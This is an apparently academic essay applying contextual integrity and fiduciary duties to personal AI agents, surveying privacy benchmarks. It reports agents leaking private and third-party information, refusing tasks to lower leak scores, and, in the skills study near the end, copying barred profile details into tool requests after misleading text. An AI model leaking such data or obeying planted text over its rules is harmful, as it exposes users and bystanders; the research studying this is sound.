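Lawyers, doctors and accountants do work that their clients can't easily check, and they need information that could do those clients great damage if misused. The law makes such professionals fiduciaries, who must act with loyalty and care toward a person who has entrusted something to them. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed extending the idea to online services that people trust with sensitive information. An information fiduciary may not use that information against the client or disclose it to the client's disadvantage without permission.

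Balkin, a constitutional lawyer, wanted privacy protection that would survive a free-speech challenge in American courts. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets generally can't plead the First Amendment, although a stranger who learned the same secrets might. The lawyer's duty comes from the relationship with the client, so it doesn't restrict strangers' speech. This partly answers the First Amendment objection that Nissenbaum expected from companies when she challenged their inferences. Companies could still draw inferences about their users, but they could not use them against those users.

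In his proposal, the duties would depend on the kind of service, the trust it encourages and the dependence it creates. He did not want Facebook to owe its users everything that a pediatrician owes a patient. By that standard, a personal agent is a stronger candidate for such duties than the search engines and social networks he was writing about, because it reads the user's mail and writes letters in the user's name.

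Benthall and Shekman add an economic argument. A contract with an agent is bound to be incomplete, since nobody could list in advance everything it should and should not do with an inbox, and most people don't read the terms. Duties of loyalty and care fill the gaps, and a court can later judge whether the fiduciary met them. So besides getting the user's consent, the designer must try to ensure that consenting is in the user's interest. A permission screen that made "always allow" the easiest choice would be hard to justify under this standard.

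They turn these duties into questions for designers, in this order:

1. In what social context will the system operate, and what are that context's purposes, roles and norms?
2. Who are the principals, the people it must serve?
3. How will the designer assess their interests?
4. If there are several principals, how will the system combine their interests?
5. Is the system loyal to those interests?
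6. How much care does the context require?

Existing professions offer more specific rules to borrow. A trustee may not mix trust property with other property. A provider following a similar rule would keep a user's mail apart from the data it uses for its own business. The agent could still combine the woman's calendar with her mail, but the provider could not add the result to an advertising profile.

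*Who Does Your AI Work For* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. If it did, the system would have to disclose any conflict of interest, and if a conflict was harmful enough to the user, it could decline to answer and explain why.

### Objections, and duties as transmission principles

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that companies whose business depends on surveillance can be loyal to the people they watch. Directors of a company such as Facebook already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from the data that users want protected. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that American corporate law never lets directors break the company's legal obligations to raise profits. If a statute required loyalty to users, obeying it would be part of the directors' job. Financial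 firms also have shareholders but still owe duties to their clients, and self-interest is the usual reason for imposing such duties.

Tuch seems right about corporate law, but Khan and Pozen also fear that fiduciary duties would make people complacent about the power of the largest platforms. A provider with access to half a country's inboxes would be alarming even if it were perfectly loyal, and Tuch's reply does less to address this concern.

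Another common criticism, according to *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, is that loyalty is too vague. Tuch concedes that its advocates need to be more specific. For a personal agent, even the first question on Benthall and Shekman's list is hard to answer. They write that in law nobody is a fiduciary for all purposes, and that a person owes these duties because of a role in a particular context. An agent that handles someone's whole life has no single context to name. Stanford HAI's brief limits loyalty to the delegated task, which makes the context easier to identify. But the brief leaves open what the provider owes between tasks, when its computers still hold the mail it has read and the notes it has saved.

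Contextual integrity can make loyalty more precise. Benthall and Shekman observe that many of a fiduciary's specific duties govern information going to or from the fiduciary, so they can be written as transmission principles. Confidentiality forbids the fiduciary to disclose information for its own benefit. The duty of disclosure requires it to tell the principal relevant facts, such as a conflict of interest. In the calendar query, the agent and its provider would receive the appointments on condition that they use them only for the woman's errand, keep them confidential, and tell her of anything that might divide their loyalty.

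An auditor could test loyalty if it is written this way. This wording also helps explain what is wrong when the agent drops the posting abroad without telling its user. If the agent has a duty to tell her when it filters her results by a guess about her health, not telling her breaks an informational norm.

Someone still has to write the condition, and a company that writes its own will probably write a mild one. The condition also protects only the principal. "Use this only for the user's benefit" does not protect the colleague who wrote that she was thinking of quitting, and it may even encourage the agent to use her remark against her.

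### People who never chose the agent

Most of an inbox is other people's writing. The colleague sent her remark to a friend, and if the friend's agent runs in a company's cloud, that company now has it too. The choice among the three views of the agent matters more to her than to the user. If the agent counts as a tool, her remark has reached only her friend. If it counts as a secretary, she might have marked the invitation "personal", as people once marked letters to keep a secretary from opening them, but she had no way of knowing that her friend had one. If it counts as a channel, a company she may never have dealt with has learned that she wants to leave her job.

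User consent doesn't protect the colleague who wrote the message, because only the user is asked. Treating privacy as control over one's information works only slightly better, since people couldn't search their own mail if every correspondent had a veto. Contextual integrity separates the subject of the information from the user, so an analyst has to ask what the colleague could expect when she wrote. She could expect her friend to read the message, and perhaps to search for it later with software, but she would not expect it to appear in a report to their manager. The analyst can therefore accept the search and reject the report without asking for her consent to either.

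To follow such norms, an agent must first recognize whom a piece of information is about. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests this for interdependent privacy, where one person's privacy depends on what others share. The problem arises with contact lists, group photos, meeting notes and calendar entries.

The researchers started from existing privacy scenarios, each described by the five parameters. A language model rewrote them to include at least one secondary subject, someone other than the main subject whom the same data would expose. After checks, 97 short stories remained, each with a vague instruction to share something. The researchers withheld from the tested models a final sentence stating what the sharing would reveal about the secondary subjects.

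Eight open-weight models then answered nine questions about each story, in five wordings. Seven questions asked for facts, such as who was sending and whom the data concerned. One asked whether the data belonged to several people, and the last asked whether sharing would be appropriate. Two other language-model runs served as judges. The ranges below cover all eight models and both judges.

| Question in IDP-Bench | Lowest score | Highest score |
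|---|---|---|
| Who is the main subject? | 38% | 77% |
| Who are the secondary subjects? | 54% | 80% |
| What would sharing reveal about them? | 48% | 95% |
| Do several people co-own the data? | 4% | 98% |
| Would sharing be appropriate? | 60% | 96% |

Six of the eight models scored above 90% on co-ownership, so most could tell that other people were involved, but identifying those people was harder. Qwen2.5-72B identified the secondary subjects only 61% to 64% of the time yet rejected the sharing in more than 90% of cases, so it often reached the expected verdict without identifying the people it protected.

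The benchmark is a weak test of judgment, though, because the expected answer is always yes to the co-ownership question and always no to the sharing question. A model that objected to everything would get full marks on the sharing question but be useless as an assistant. The models also come from families released in 2024, and none was acting as an agent with tools. Their difficulty identifying secondary subjects is more informative, because an agent can't keep a confidence if it has lost track of whose it was.

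People may also have different expectations when an agent discloses private information. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 Americans to judge messages that disclosed private matters. Each participant took the role of sender, subject or recipient, and either a human or the sender's AI agent wrote to the recipient. Every disclosure came in nine versions, from vague and anonymous to detailed and named.

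People were less tolerant of names and other identifying details when an agent sent the message, though they were no less accepting overall. Among recipients of news about somebody else, acceptance of messages that named the person fell by 13 to 15 percentage points when an agent sent them, while acceptance of the more detailed anonymous versions rose by 14 to 16 points. This suggests that agents should leave out names unless the task needs them. Among the people whom the messages were about, the researchers found no significant shift for any particular version, perhaps because who wrote the message may not matter much to them once their secret has been shared.

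On average, two people in the same role who judged the same scenario agreed on only 59% of its versions, so an agent that knows the general norm could still misjudge a particular friend.

### A friend's confidence

An agent's loyalty to its user can conflict with a norm owed to someone else. In an invented case, Maya and her friend Tom have applied for the same promotion. Tom once wrote to Maya in confidence that his father had had a stroke. Their running club's calendar shows that he has dropped out of every weekend run until June. The job posting, saved in Maya's files, mentions weekend shifts. Maya asks her agent for a letter that makes the strongest case for her.

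The agent reads all three items and infers that Tom probably can't work weekends. Tom told Maya about the stroke but not about his availability on weekends, and she hasn't worked it out. On a strict view of loyalty, the agent should use the inference, much as a lawyer uses what she knows about the other side.

The agent could write that the other candidate has a sick father. That directly breaks Tom's confidence, since the subject is Tom, the information type is his family's health, and the recipient is a manager who may decide his career. It could instead write that Maya, "unlike others", has no family commitments at weekends. If the manager knows there are only two candidates, this reveals nearly as much, and *PrivacyFlow* would count it as a failure because the recipient can deduce the fact.

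The third option is to write that Maya is free every weekend. This is true, concerns only her, and is clearly relevant to the posting. A good test is whether the agent would have written the same sentence without reading Tom's email. If so, it has not used his information. If it moved her weekend availability to the opening line because of what it had inferred, it has used what he shared in confidence against him, even though the manager learns nothing about Tom and a check of the five parameters finds nothing wrong.

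The conflict here is smaller than it looks, because Maya received the news in confidence and wasn't free to use it against Tom either. An agent acting for her shouldn't have more freedom than she has. Loyalty to Maya means doing everything for her that she could decently do herself. The agent should write the third letter using only the posting, and keep its inference about Tom out of its notes.

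The case is harder if Maya tells the agent to mention the stroke. *AI Agents and the Law* proposes that an agent stay loyal to its principal except where that means breaking the law, and betraying a friend is usually legal. Under that rule the agent should usually obey, even though the flow still violates contextual integrity. A refusal would barely inconvenience Maya, because she can type the sentence herself. But if the agent refuses, a company's software is enforcing Tom's claims against the person it is supposed to serve, and many users would resent that. A human secretary would probably ask whether she was sure and then type it.

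Asking Maya is the better default for an agent too, as long as it reminds her that Tom wrote in confidence. This leaves the decision, and most of the blame, with her, but it doesn't help Tom much. Contextual integrity can establish that the letter would wrong him, but not whether Maya's agent should stop it.

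## Which norms apply when contexts mix

Suppose Lena has a hospital scan on Thursday morning, when she was due to review a design with her colleague Omar. She asks her agent to move the meeting. Omar has already bought a train ticket, and people at their company expect a reason from anyone who cancels at short notice. A patient normally decides who outside the hospital hears about a scan. The agent should therefore give Omar a reason under workplace norms, but healthcare norms require it not to mention the scan unless Lena decides otherwise.

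Most people in her position would write that they have a medical appointment they can't move. That gives Omar a good reason and leaves out the details. Illness has always affected work, so workplaces have their own norms for medical information, and an agent can often follow them.

Sometimes no such compromise exists. If Lena were an airline pilot and the scan followed a seizure, her employer's safety rules might require a report that she would expect her hospital to withhold. Contextual integrity has no general rule for such conflicts between contexts. As Diamantis points out, Nissenbaum wrote in *Privacy in Context* that she could think of no way to deal with them "except case-by-case", and that some might be intractable.

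Case-by-case judgment is less practical for an agent that sends messages all day than for an ethics committee. A workable default would be to look for a message that both contexts allow, such as "I have an appointment I can't move", and ask the user if there is none. This errs toward saying too little, but Lena can tell Omar more later.

### The secretary and the search engine

That default works only if the agent knows the norms of each context, and few norms yet cover the information that passes between a user, an agent and its provider. For a new practice, the procedure in *Privacy in Context* starts from the nearest established practice and presumes in favor of that practice's norms.

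For web search, Nissenbaum chose the library as the established practice. Librarians keep borrowing records confidential, so she argued that search companies should treat queries the same way. For a personal agent, two obvious candidates are the human secretary and the commercial search engine as people now know it. They lead to different verdicts on Lena's errand:

| What happens | Compared with a secretary | Compared with a search engine |
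|---|---|---|
| The agent searches old mail about the scan | Fine if the errand requires it | Fine, since search engines search |
| The agent gives Omar a reason | Fine if discreet | No guidance, since a search engine doesn't write to colleagues |
| The provider keeps a record of the scan | Suspect once the errand is over | Ordinary, like a search log |
| The provider uses the scan to choose advertisements | A betrayal | Ordinary business |

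The provider does the same thing in both columns, but it has to justify the advertisements only if the agent is compared to a secretary. The secretary seems the better comparison because the agent writes to people in Lena's name, and the norms for search engines don't cover that. A provider could object that, unlike a secretary, the agent works for a million people at once from a company's data center.

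Choosing a familiar context as a model for a new one doesn't settle which norms apply. Prégent (2025), in *Why You Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects that newspapers, magazines and the Yellow Pages are also public stores of information, and that their norms favor open access. If Nissenbaum had compared web search with those instead of with a library, tracking people's queries might have looked normal. Even with the library as her model, she had to choose between norms. The Library Bill of Rights supports strict confidentiality, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA Patriot Act let the government see library records.

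Diamantis reports that he had to show his driver's license to get a library card for his son, and that giving a false identity would have been a felony. If Google is like a library, it could demand identification before every search.

### Do careful analysts reach the same answer?

The sociologist James B. Rule thinks that reasonable observers would almost never agree on which norm should prevail. His argument, as Prégent and Diamantis present it, has three parts. First, people have always disputed the meaning of the values used in the evaluation, such as justice and democracy. Second, the values of a particular context are hard to identify. Nissenbaum lists relieving suffering and curing illness as values of American healthcare, but Prégent notes that someone observing how the system actually runs could name efficiency and getting drugs to market quickly. Third, the theory has to get from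 how people behave to how they ought to behave, and Rule thinks analysts fill that gap with their own politics. He expects the result to be "friendly persuasion" more often than a uniquely right answer.

The legal scholar Michael Birnhack made a similar complaint in 2011, writing that the procedure looks neutral but many of its stages depend on the judgment of whoever applies it. *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (Birnhack, 2025) defends the rival view that people should decide whether, when and how to disclose their data. This view clearly implies that Lena's agent should ask her, but it doesn't settle what the agent may do with other people's messages.

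According to Prégent, Nissenbaum replies that where no relevant norm exists, the other theories of privacy can't justify an answer either. That is fair but not very comforting. It is more useful to check whether the verdict depends on which comparison the analyst picks. Neither a secretary nor a librarian would tell Omar which part of Lena's body the hospital is scanning. When every plausible comparison leads to the same verdict, the choice between them doesn't matter. The comparisons differ mostly over what the provider may keep and use, so Rule's and Birnhack's objection is strongest there.

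### Practices without a precursor

Prégent also thinks it is a mistake to borrow norms from another context. According to the theory, norms deserve respect because they developed over time within a particular context to serve its purposes. Library norms therefore have authority in libraries but not on the web. She accepts judging a doctor's AI assistant by the existing norms of healthcare, because the context stays the same. She would add a rule against comparisons across contexts, which might exclude both the secretary and the search engine as models for an agent that works in every part of its user's life.

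Nissenbaum had already conceded part of this point in 2019, when she accepted that countless new practices have no reasonable precursor and that the analyst can evaluate them without first making the comparison.

For the provider's record of Lena's scan, the analyst would note that a company received information about her health so that an agent could move a meeting. Keeping the record does little for Lena once the meeting has moved, and it could harm her if it leaked. It might also discourage patients from using agents to book medical care. These considerations count against the record even without a comparison to secretaries. But skipping that comparison also removes the presumption in favor of the older norm. The provider no longer starts with the burden of justifying a departure from that norm, and the case against the record rests entirely on the kind of weighing that Rule distrusts.

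Prégent's main argument is that even this fails for socially disruptive technologies, which change values as well as norms. Her examples include civil aviation, the contraceptive pill and the atomic bomb. For some time after such a technology arrives, people no longer hold the old values and haven't settled on new ones, so the analyst has no stable values to weigh. She concludes that analysts can use contextual integrity to judge these technologies, but only in retrospect.

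Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, take nearly the opposite view. They consider the evaluation crucial for disruptive technologies, because a practice can break existing norms and still serve a context's purposes. Prégent anticipates this defense and answers that an evaluator who picks a lenient precursor may never find a violation, and so never reach the evaluation. That is a good objection to the 2010 procedure but a weak one to the 2019 version, which evaluates the practice whether or not it breaks an older norm.

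Personal agents probably aren't disruptive in Prégent's sense. Lena's hospital still exists to treat her, and her company still needs its design reviewed. Agents have changed who reads and writes the messages, but so far they haven't changed what medicine or work is for. Prégent concedes that she has no clear threshold for how much disruption is too much.

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of passenger records, avoids the dispute by taking its norms from law and leaving the evaluation to European rights law. It uses contextual integrity only to describe the flows in air and sea travel. This approach works where a legislature has already written detailed rules.

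### Measuring norms

If analysts disagree about a norm, they can ask the public. The usual method is a factorial vignette survey, in which researchers describe an information flow, vary its parameters and ask whether each version is acceptable. The course slides *Contextual Integrity* give the example of a professor who tells the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. Researchers could change the recipient to the student's parents and compare the answers to see how much the recipient matters.

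Nissenbaum ran two large surveys of this kind with the business ethicist Kirsten Martin. People responded to all five parameters, and when a description left one out, they interpreted it in different ways. This supports the theory's requirement that a norm specify all five. Diamantis also cites their findings that people thought commercial use of information inappropriate even when the person had disclosed it willingly, and that women objected more than men to employers using marital status in job applications. A single average can therefore hide disagreement. Guo and colleagues surveyed people about AI agents and found disagreement even between people in the same role.

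There are also too many possible flows to ask about each one. Ten options for each of the five parameters give 100,000 flows, and a task that spans two contexts adds more. Researchers must ask about a sample and estimate the rest. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for language models, partly because social norms are hard to define. Benchmark builders often use a language model's labels in place of norms.

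People may also accept a flow because they have no choice. At the June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty presented interviews with 19 high school students about the software their schools use. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that most of the students were comfortable with the collection of academic data and tended to trust any platform their school had adopted, which the researchers called a "school halo effect". About half were uneasy about software that monitored their devices and behavior. The students had to use these systems, so their comfort may have been mere compliance. The same would apply to employees whose company requires them to use an agent.

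Even a perfect survey would measure only what people accept. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, find that quantitative studies in their field mostly identify which flows people consider appropriate and rarely evaluate those flows with the full theory. Martin and Nissenbaum themselves treat popular opinion as only one of the things that make an expectation legitimate.

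### People whom the norms leave out

McDonald and Forte (2020), in *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the privacy needs of vulnerable people. Vulnerable people have little say in what others agree is appropriate, and powerful people can make a violation seem normal.

Most couples who share a family calendar might be happy for an agent to add each partner's appointments to it. But if a woman is secretly seeing a lawyer about leaving her violent husband, adding that appointment could put her in danger. The agent would have followed the common norm exactly, and most couples surveyed would probably have approved of that norm.

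Defenders reply that the theory is also a way to evaluate existing norms, as in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025). *When PETs misbehave* (2023), a study of privacy-enhancing technologies, acknowledges that the theory is biased toward established norms but adds that breaking a harmful norm can benefit society. Nissenbaum grants that critical theorists may call her trust in settled norms naive, since the powerful often set them. She hopes that a clear-eyed evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention" as well as any other method would.

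These replies show that people can use the theory to condemn a bad norm, but not that anyone will notice one. In the 2010 procedure, an evaluation starts when a new flow departs from an old norm, and the calendar entry doesn't depart from one. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, Van de Poel (2022) raises the related worry that the theory's conservatism may become a problem when technology raises new kinds of moral issues. The 2019 procedure does better because it can start without a departure, but somebody still has to think of the case of the woman with the lawyer. A designer who can't foresee every such case could have the agent ask each family member privately before it first adds their appointments to a shared calendar.

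### Norms that companies can move

Diamantis argues that companies would also win in court by changing the norms slowly. A provider might first delete Lena's calendar entries after each errand. A year later it might keep them for a month, then indefinitely to improve its suggestions, and finally use them to choose advertisements. Each change from the previous practice would be small, so few users would sue, and each new practice would become the baseline for the next. *Privacy in Context* itself acknowledged that the framework seems to have no buffer against such gradual shifts. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) see the same pattern in existing privacy law, where the test in effect becomes "whatever people will tolerate".

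Judges' mistakes would make this worse. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can change it slightly and try again, but a practice wrongly allowed spreads and people come to expect it, which makes the mistake hard to undo. Diamantis argues that precedent would help little because a ruling about one context is little guide to the next. Judges looking for evidence of what the parties expected would also turn to privacy policies, which the companies write.

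He goes too far in claiming that the theory offers no recourse once a norm has shifted, since Nissenbaum's fourth thesis applies to settled norms as well as new practices. Still, people rarely feel wronged by what they have come to expect, so they are unlikely to sue.

Diamantis suggests three changes: giving priority to one party's view of the context, ranking the values that judges must weigh, and banning some practices outright. He doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity. The bans, at least, seem compatible with it, because contexts already contain strict prohibitions, such as the rule in many places against showing a marked ballot. A ban on using the contents of people's mail for advertising would stop the provider's final step even if the provider had reached it gradually. Diamantis also concedes that every rival theory may be worse. Courts that rely on consent, for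 example, have to deal with users who click "I agree" without reading.

A company can also influence expectations much faster through design. At the 2026 symposium, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe called this "context gaming". According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary, an organization shapes what users expect, or exploits cues about the context, to make a questionable flow look acceptable. One method is the dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. An agent with a human name and a secretary's manner might lead Lena to confide in it as she would in a secretary, even though its terms of service let the provider treat what she says the way a search engine treats queries.

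Apthorpe proposes using contextual integrity together with data minimization, the legal principle that an organization should collect only the data its purpose requires. Moving one meeting doesn't require a permanent record of a hospital scan, however friendly the agent seems. But a company can get around data minimization by defining its purpose as "a fully personalized assistant" and then claiming to need everything. Contextual integrity helps here because it takes into account whether users would expect that purpose. The two tests mostly fail in different cases, so a company would find it harder to get around both.

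### When agents copy one another

Norms might also shift without any company intending it, if agents follow the behavior of other agents. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) tested this by simulating Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network whose members are AI agents. They created 2,533 agents running on three versions of GPT-5 and gave each a fictional user with about 97 personal details. Over 25 simulated days, the agents read, posted and replied in 124 communities, and could save notes to memory. No one asked them to reveal anything about their users.

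They wrote roughly 111,000 posts and replies, and about 2,500 of these revealed private details. Replies leaked such details 12.8% of the time after a reply that had leaked, and 1.6% of the time after one that hadn't. The researchers call this eightfold difference social contagion.

Replies may leak more often after a leak partly because of where the agents were writing. More than 16% of the content in a community for introductions contained leaks, compared with under 2% in some technical communities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of all replies are in communities where 16% of replies leak, the rest are in communities where 1% leak, and no agent influences any other. A reply would still leak 7.9% of the time after a leak and 1.6% of the time after a clean reply, because leaks are concentrated in the same communities. The community's topic alone could therefore produce nearly a fivefold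 difference.

A second experiment was better suited to isolating influence. The researchers froze the simulated network and made five versions of it. One had no added posts. In the others, a fictitious agent casually shared details about its user, in anywhere from a single post to a post in every community. The researchers then placed single agents in these versions for 7,000 runs, using seven models from OpenAI and Google. But the main results compare models and instructions rather than the five versions, so they don't show how much the added posts mattered.

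Telling the models not to disclose private information helped GPT-5 much more than GPT-4o. The number of posts and replies that leaked it fell from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

The leak counts are probably higher than the number of broken norms. The model that judged each post was given the user's profile but not the surrounding thread, so its judgments couldn't account for what the community expected. Priyanshu and colleagues call their figures an upper bound. The largest category was general identity, such as names, which people often give when they introduce themselves.

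When people introduce themselves, each newcomer reveals something personal and learns something about the others in return. The agents that gave their users' names in an introductions thread were instead sharing someone else's details to join the conversation. Even if every agent in a thread did this, it wouldn't become an appropriate norm, because the users whose details they shared had no part in the exchange.

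## What tests of agents have measured

Most tests of personal agents give the agent one task and one recipient, which makes a disclosure easier to judge than it was on the simulated Moltbook. Turning the theory into a score then takes four steps:

1. Researchers write a scenario with a user, a recipient, a task and the contents of the user's applications.
2. They label the items that the recipient needs and the items that the recipient should not get.
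3. The agent does the task.
4. A program or another language model compares the agent's message with the labels.

The leak rate is usually the share of scenarios in which the agent discloses at least one forbidden item. Tests also list the items the agent needs to share, so it can't score well by saying nothing.

In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) developed an early form of this method for agents, without the list of needed items. They collected 493 norm-breaking flows from US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and crowdworkers, and described each by the five parameters. GPT-4 expanded each flow into a short story, and then into a record of everything an agent had read and done before its final message. The model under test wrote only that message. In one case, John's agent writes to his manager after reading a calendar that lists a lunch with a recruiter. Even when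 told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked private information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%. GPT-4 did well when asked whether such disclosures were acceptable, so it often broke norms that it could recognize.

### The sick-day message

In PrivacyLens, the model under test doesn't control what the agent reads. In *AgentSCOPE*, Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) let each agent choose what to read and judged every step. They wrote 62 scenarios about a fictional woman, Emma, whose assistant can use her mail, calendar, contacts and files. In one, Emma is ill and asks the assistant to tell her manager, Michael. They describe such a run with a Privacy Flow Graph, a diagram in which each arrow represents one transfer of information and is labeled with the five parameters.

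| Flow | What passes | When it counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Emma to the agent | Her request | If she reveals more than the task needs |
| Agent to the applications | Its queries | If it asks for more than the task needs |
| Applications to the agent | Michael's contact details, her meetings, her fertility appointments and emails about IVF | Here, because the task doesn't need the fertility information |
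| Agent to Michael | The message | If it mentions the treatment |

A scenario can count as a violation even if the final message to Michael is discreet. Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the final message leaked information in 24% to 40% of scenarios, but a violation occurred somewhere in the process in 82% to 94%.

The higher figure counts tool returns to the agent as violations, which assumes that the agent is a recipient. If the agent is only a tool, Emma's appointments have reached nobody but Emma. If it is a delegate, the flow happened, but the agent is hardly to blame, because it has to open her calendar to find out which meetings she will miss, and the calendar application sends the private entries along with the rest. The figure is easiest to defend if the agent is a channel, because the provider then receives entries about a fertility treatment that weren't needed for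 the errand.

Ngong and colleagues found that most violations arose in Emma's requests and in the data the tools returned, and fewer in the agent's own queries and messages, the two steps it controls. So the 82% to 94% figures mainly reflect how much applications return and users reveal, and the 24% to 40% figures are the better measure of an agent's discretion.

The higher figure also depends on the method used to detect violations. When the researchers searched for keywords instead of using a language model as the judge, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 82% to 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 94% to 60%. They conclude that keyword searches miss violations, which is likely. But they report no comparison with human judgments, so the judge may also have counted violations that weren't there.

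### What agents send to others

Other tests mostly score what the agent sends, not what its tools return. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 office tasks. The recipients were superiors, subordinates, peers, people elsewhere in the organization and outsiders, in equal numbers. For each task, the agent could find four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get, such as a negotiator's walk-away price.

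DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, with at least one forbidden item in 15.8% of its messages, and Grok-3 had the highest, at 50.9%. But DeepSeek-R1 also conveyed only 53% of the needed items, compared with 95% for Grok-3, so its violation rate was low partly because it shared less information. GPT-5 conveyed 93% of the needed items and violated a norm in 27.8% of tasks.

Refusals can distort a leak rate in the same way. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on AgentCIBench, their benchmark of 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with a messenger, calendar, maps, to-do list, code editor and shop. The agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average. Goel and Gurevych also calculated each agent's leak rate on only the tasks it attempted.

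| Agent on AgentCIBench | Included all needed items | Refused | Leaked | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 1.7% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 41.9% | 18.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 15.4% | 46.2% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 22.2% | 62.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

GPT-5.4 leaked only slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 when refusals were counted as runs without a leak, but the gap widens when its refusals are excluded. In this test, the agents received the applications' contents as text. When the two Claude models had to operate the applications themselves, Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other output, and Sonnet in 8 of 10. These rates are higher than in the text version, but they come from few runs.

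Fu and colleagues see a trade-off between being useful and not leaking information. Models that conveyed more tended to leak more, as did larger versions of GPT-4.1. The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that the trade-off isn't inevitable, as do the results for newer models. In October 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They tested 12 agents, each pairing a model with a framework, the software that runs the model in a loop. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, but leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework.

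The framework also affected how often agents leaked information. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. When Opus 5 ran in Claude Code and attempted each task five times, it leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent won't leak in the next.

Agents can also disclose information without writing to anyone, by including it in a request to an outside service. The user may see only the agent's final reply. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied this for skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities and may come from third parties. They gave five models an invented profile listing an age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In most sessions, misleading text presented these details as necessary for the task, though the experiment's rules barred their use.

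Each model ran 24 sessions and copied at least one barred detail in 20.8% to 75.0% of them. The researchers captured the requests locally, so nothing reached an outside service. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, but only 14 of its 24 responses contained a readable request, which may have lowered its rate. In a quarter of the sessions, the prompt didn't state the rule. In the 90 sessions where it did, the models still broke the rule in 40.

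| Test | What counts as a violation | Does the agent combine sources? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens | A reader could infer the secret from the final message | It may read several, but the score covers one secret at a time | Nine, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 |
| AgentSCOPE | Unneeded sensitive data in any flow, including tool returns | It typically reads two or three applications | Seven, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
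| CI-Work | The message reveals a forbidden item | It reads several items together, but each counts separately | Nine, including GPT-5, o3, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| AgentCIBench | The message or other output reveals a forbidden item | It sees up to six applications, but each item counts separately | Fifteen, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AgentCIScope | A protected item reaches a barred destination | It uses 2.3 applications on average, but each item counts separately | Eight, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash |
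| Dong and colleagues | A request to a tool contains a barred detail | No, all the details come from one profile | Five, from the DeepSeek V4 and Claude 4.5 and 4.6 families |

### Who decided what was inappropriate

Language models largely built these tests. In CI-Work, GPT-5.2 wrote the items, simulated the applications and judged the messages. It also relabeled its items without seeing the original labels, and rewrote any item whose new label differed. Three office employees then checked a fifth of the tasks. They agreed with the labels 82.5% to 95% of the time, and with one another 81% to 88.5% of the time. By that measure, the model labeled items about as well as another employee would. When it judged messages, its errors were mostly missed leaks that people caught, so the true violation rates are probably somewhat higher than reported.

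For AgentCIScope, a model played three invented people whose attitudes to privacy ranged from strict to relaxed, much as in CIMemories. An item stayed on the protected list only if all three objected to disclosing it. Another check compared the disclosure with the text of a privacy law. A human reviewer checked 50 tasks and agreed with 94.3% of the protected labels.

In one of the disagreements in that review, the reviewer thought hotel staff could properly hear some of a guest's personal preferences, because they could then give better service. On AgentCIScope, agents leaked personal preferences more than any other type of information, at 84.7% on average, compared with 17.1% for credit card information. Some of that difference may arise because the labels prohibit disclosures that people would accept.

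If a test drops disputed items, any leak it finds is hard to excuse, because everyone would have withheld the leaked item. But the test also loses the hard cases, such as Lena's hospital scan, where the norms of two contexts conflict.

Even clear labels can conflict with what the user asked for. In one AgentCIBench scenario, Nora has asked the user how things stand, and the user tells the agent to look through the to-do list and message her whatever is left. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 remaining tasks, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. A tactful assistant would have left those out, but the literal request covers them. Of the benchmark's 117 scenarios, 75 depend on a vague request like this.

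That may explain why added instructions helped so much. When Goel and Gurevych told three models to consider the recipient or to use only what the task required, the average leak rate on attempted tasks fell from 52% to between 16% and 19%, and the messages included more of the information the task needed. In CI-Work, instructions to withhold sensitive information reduced GPT-5's violation rate only from 27.8% to about 22%, and its messages became less complete.

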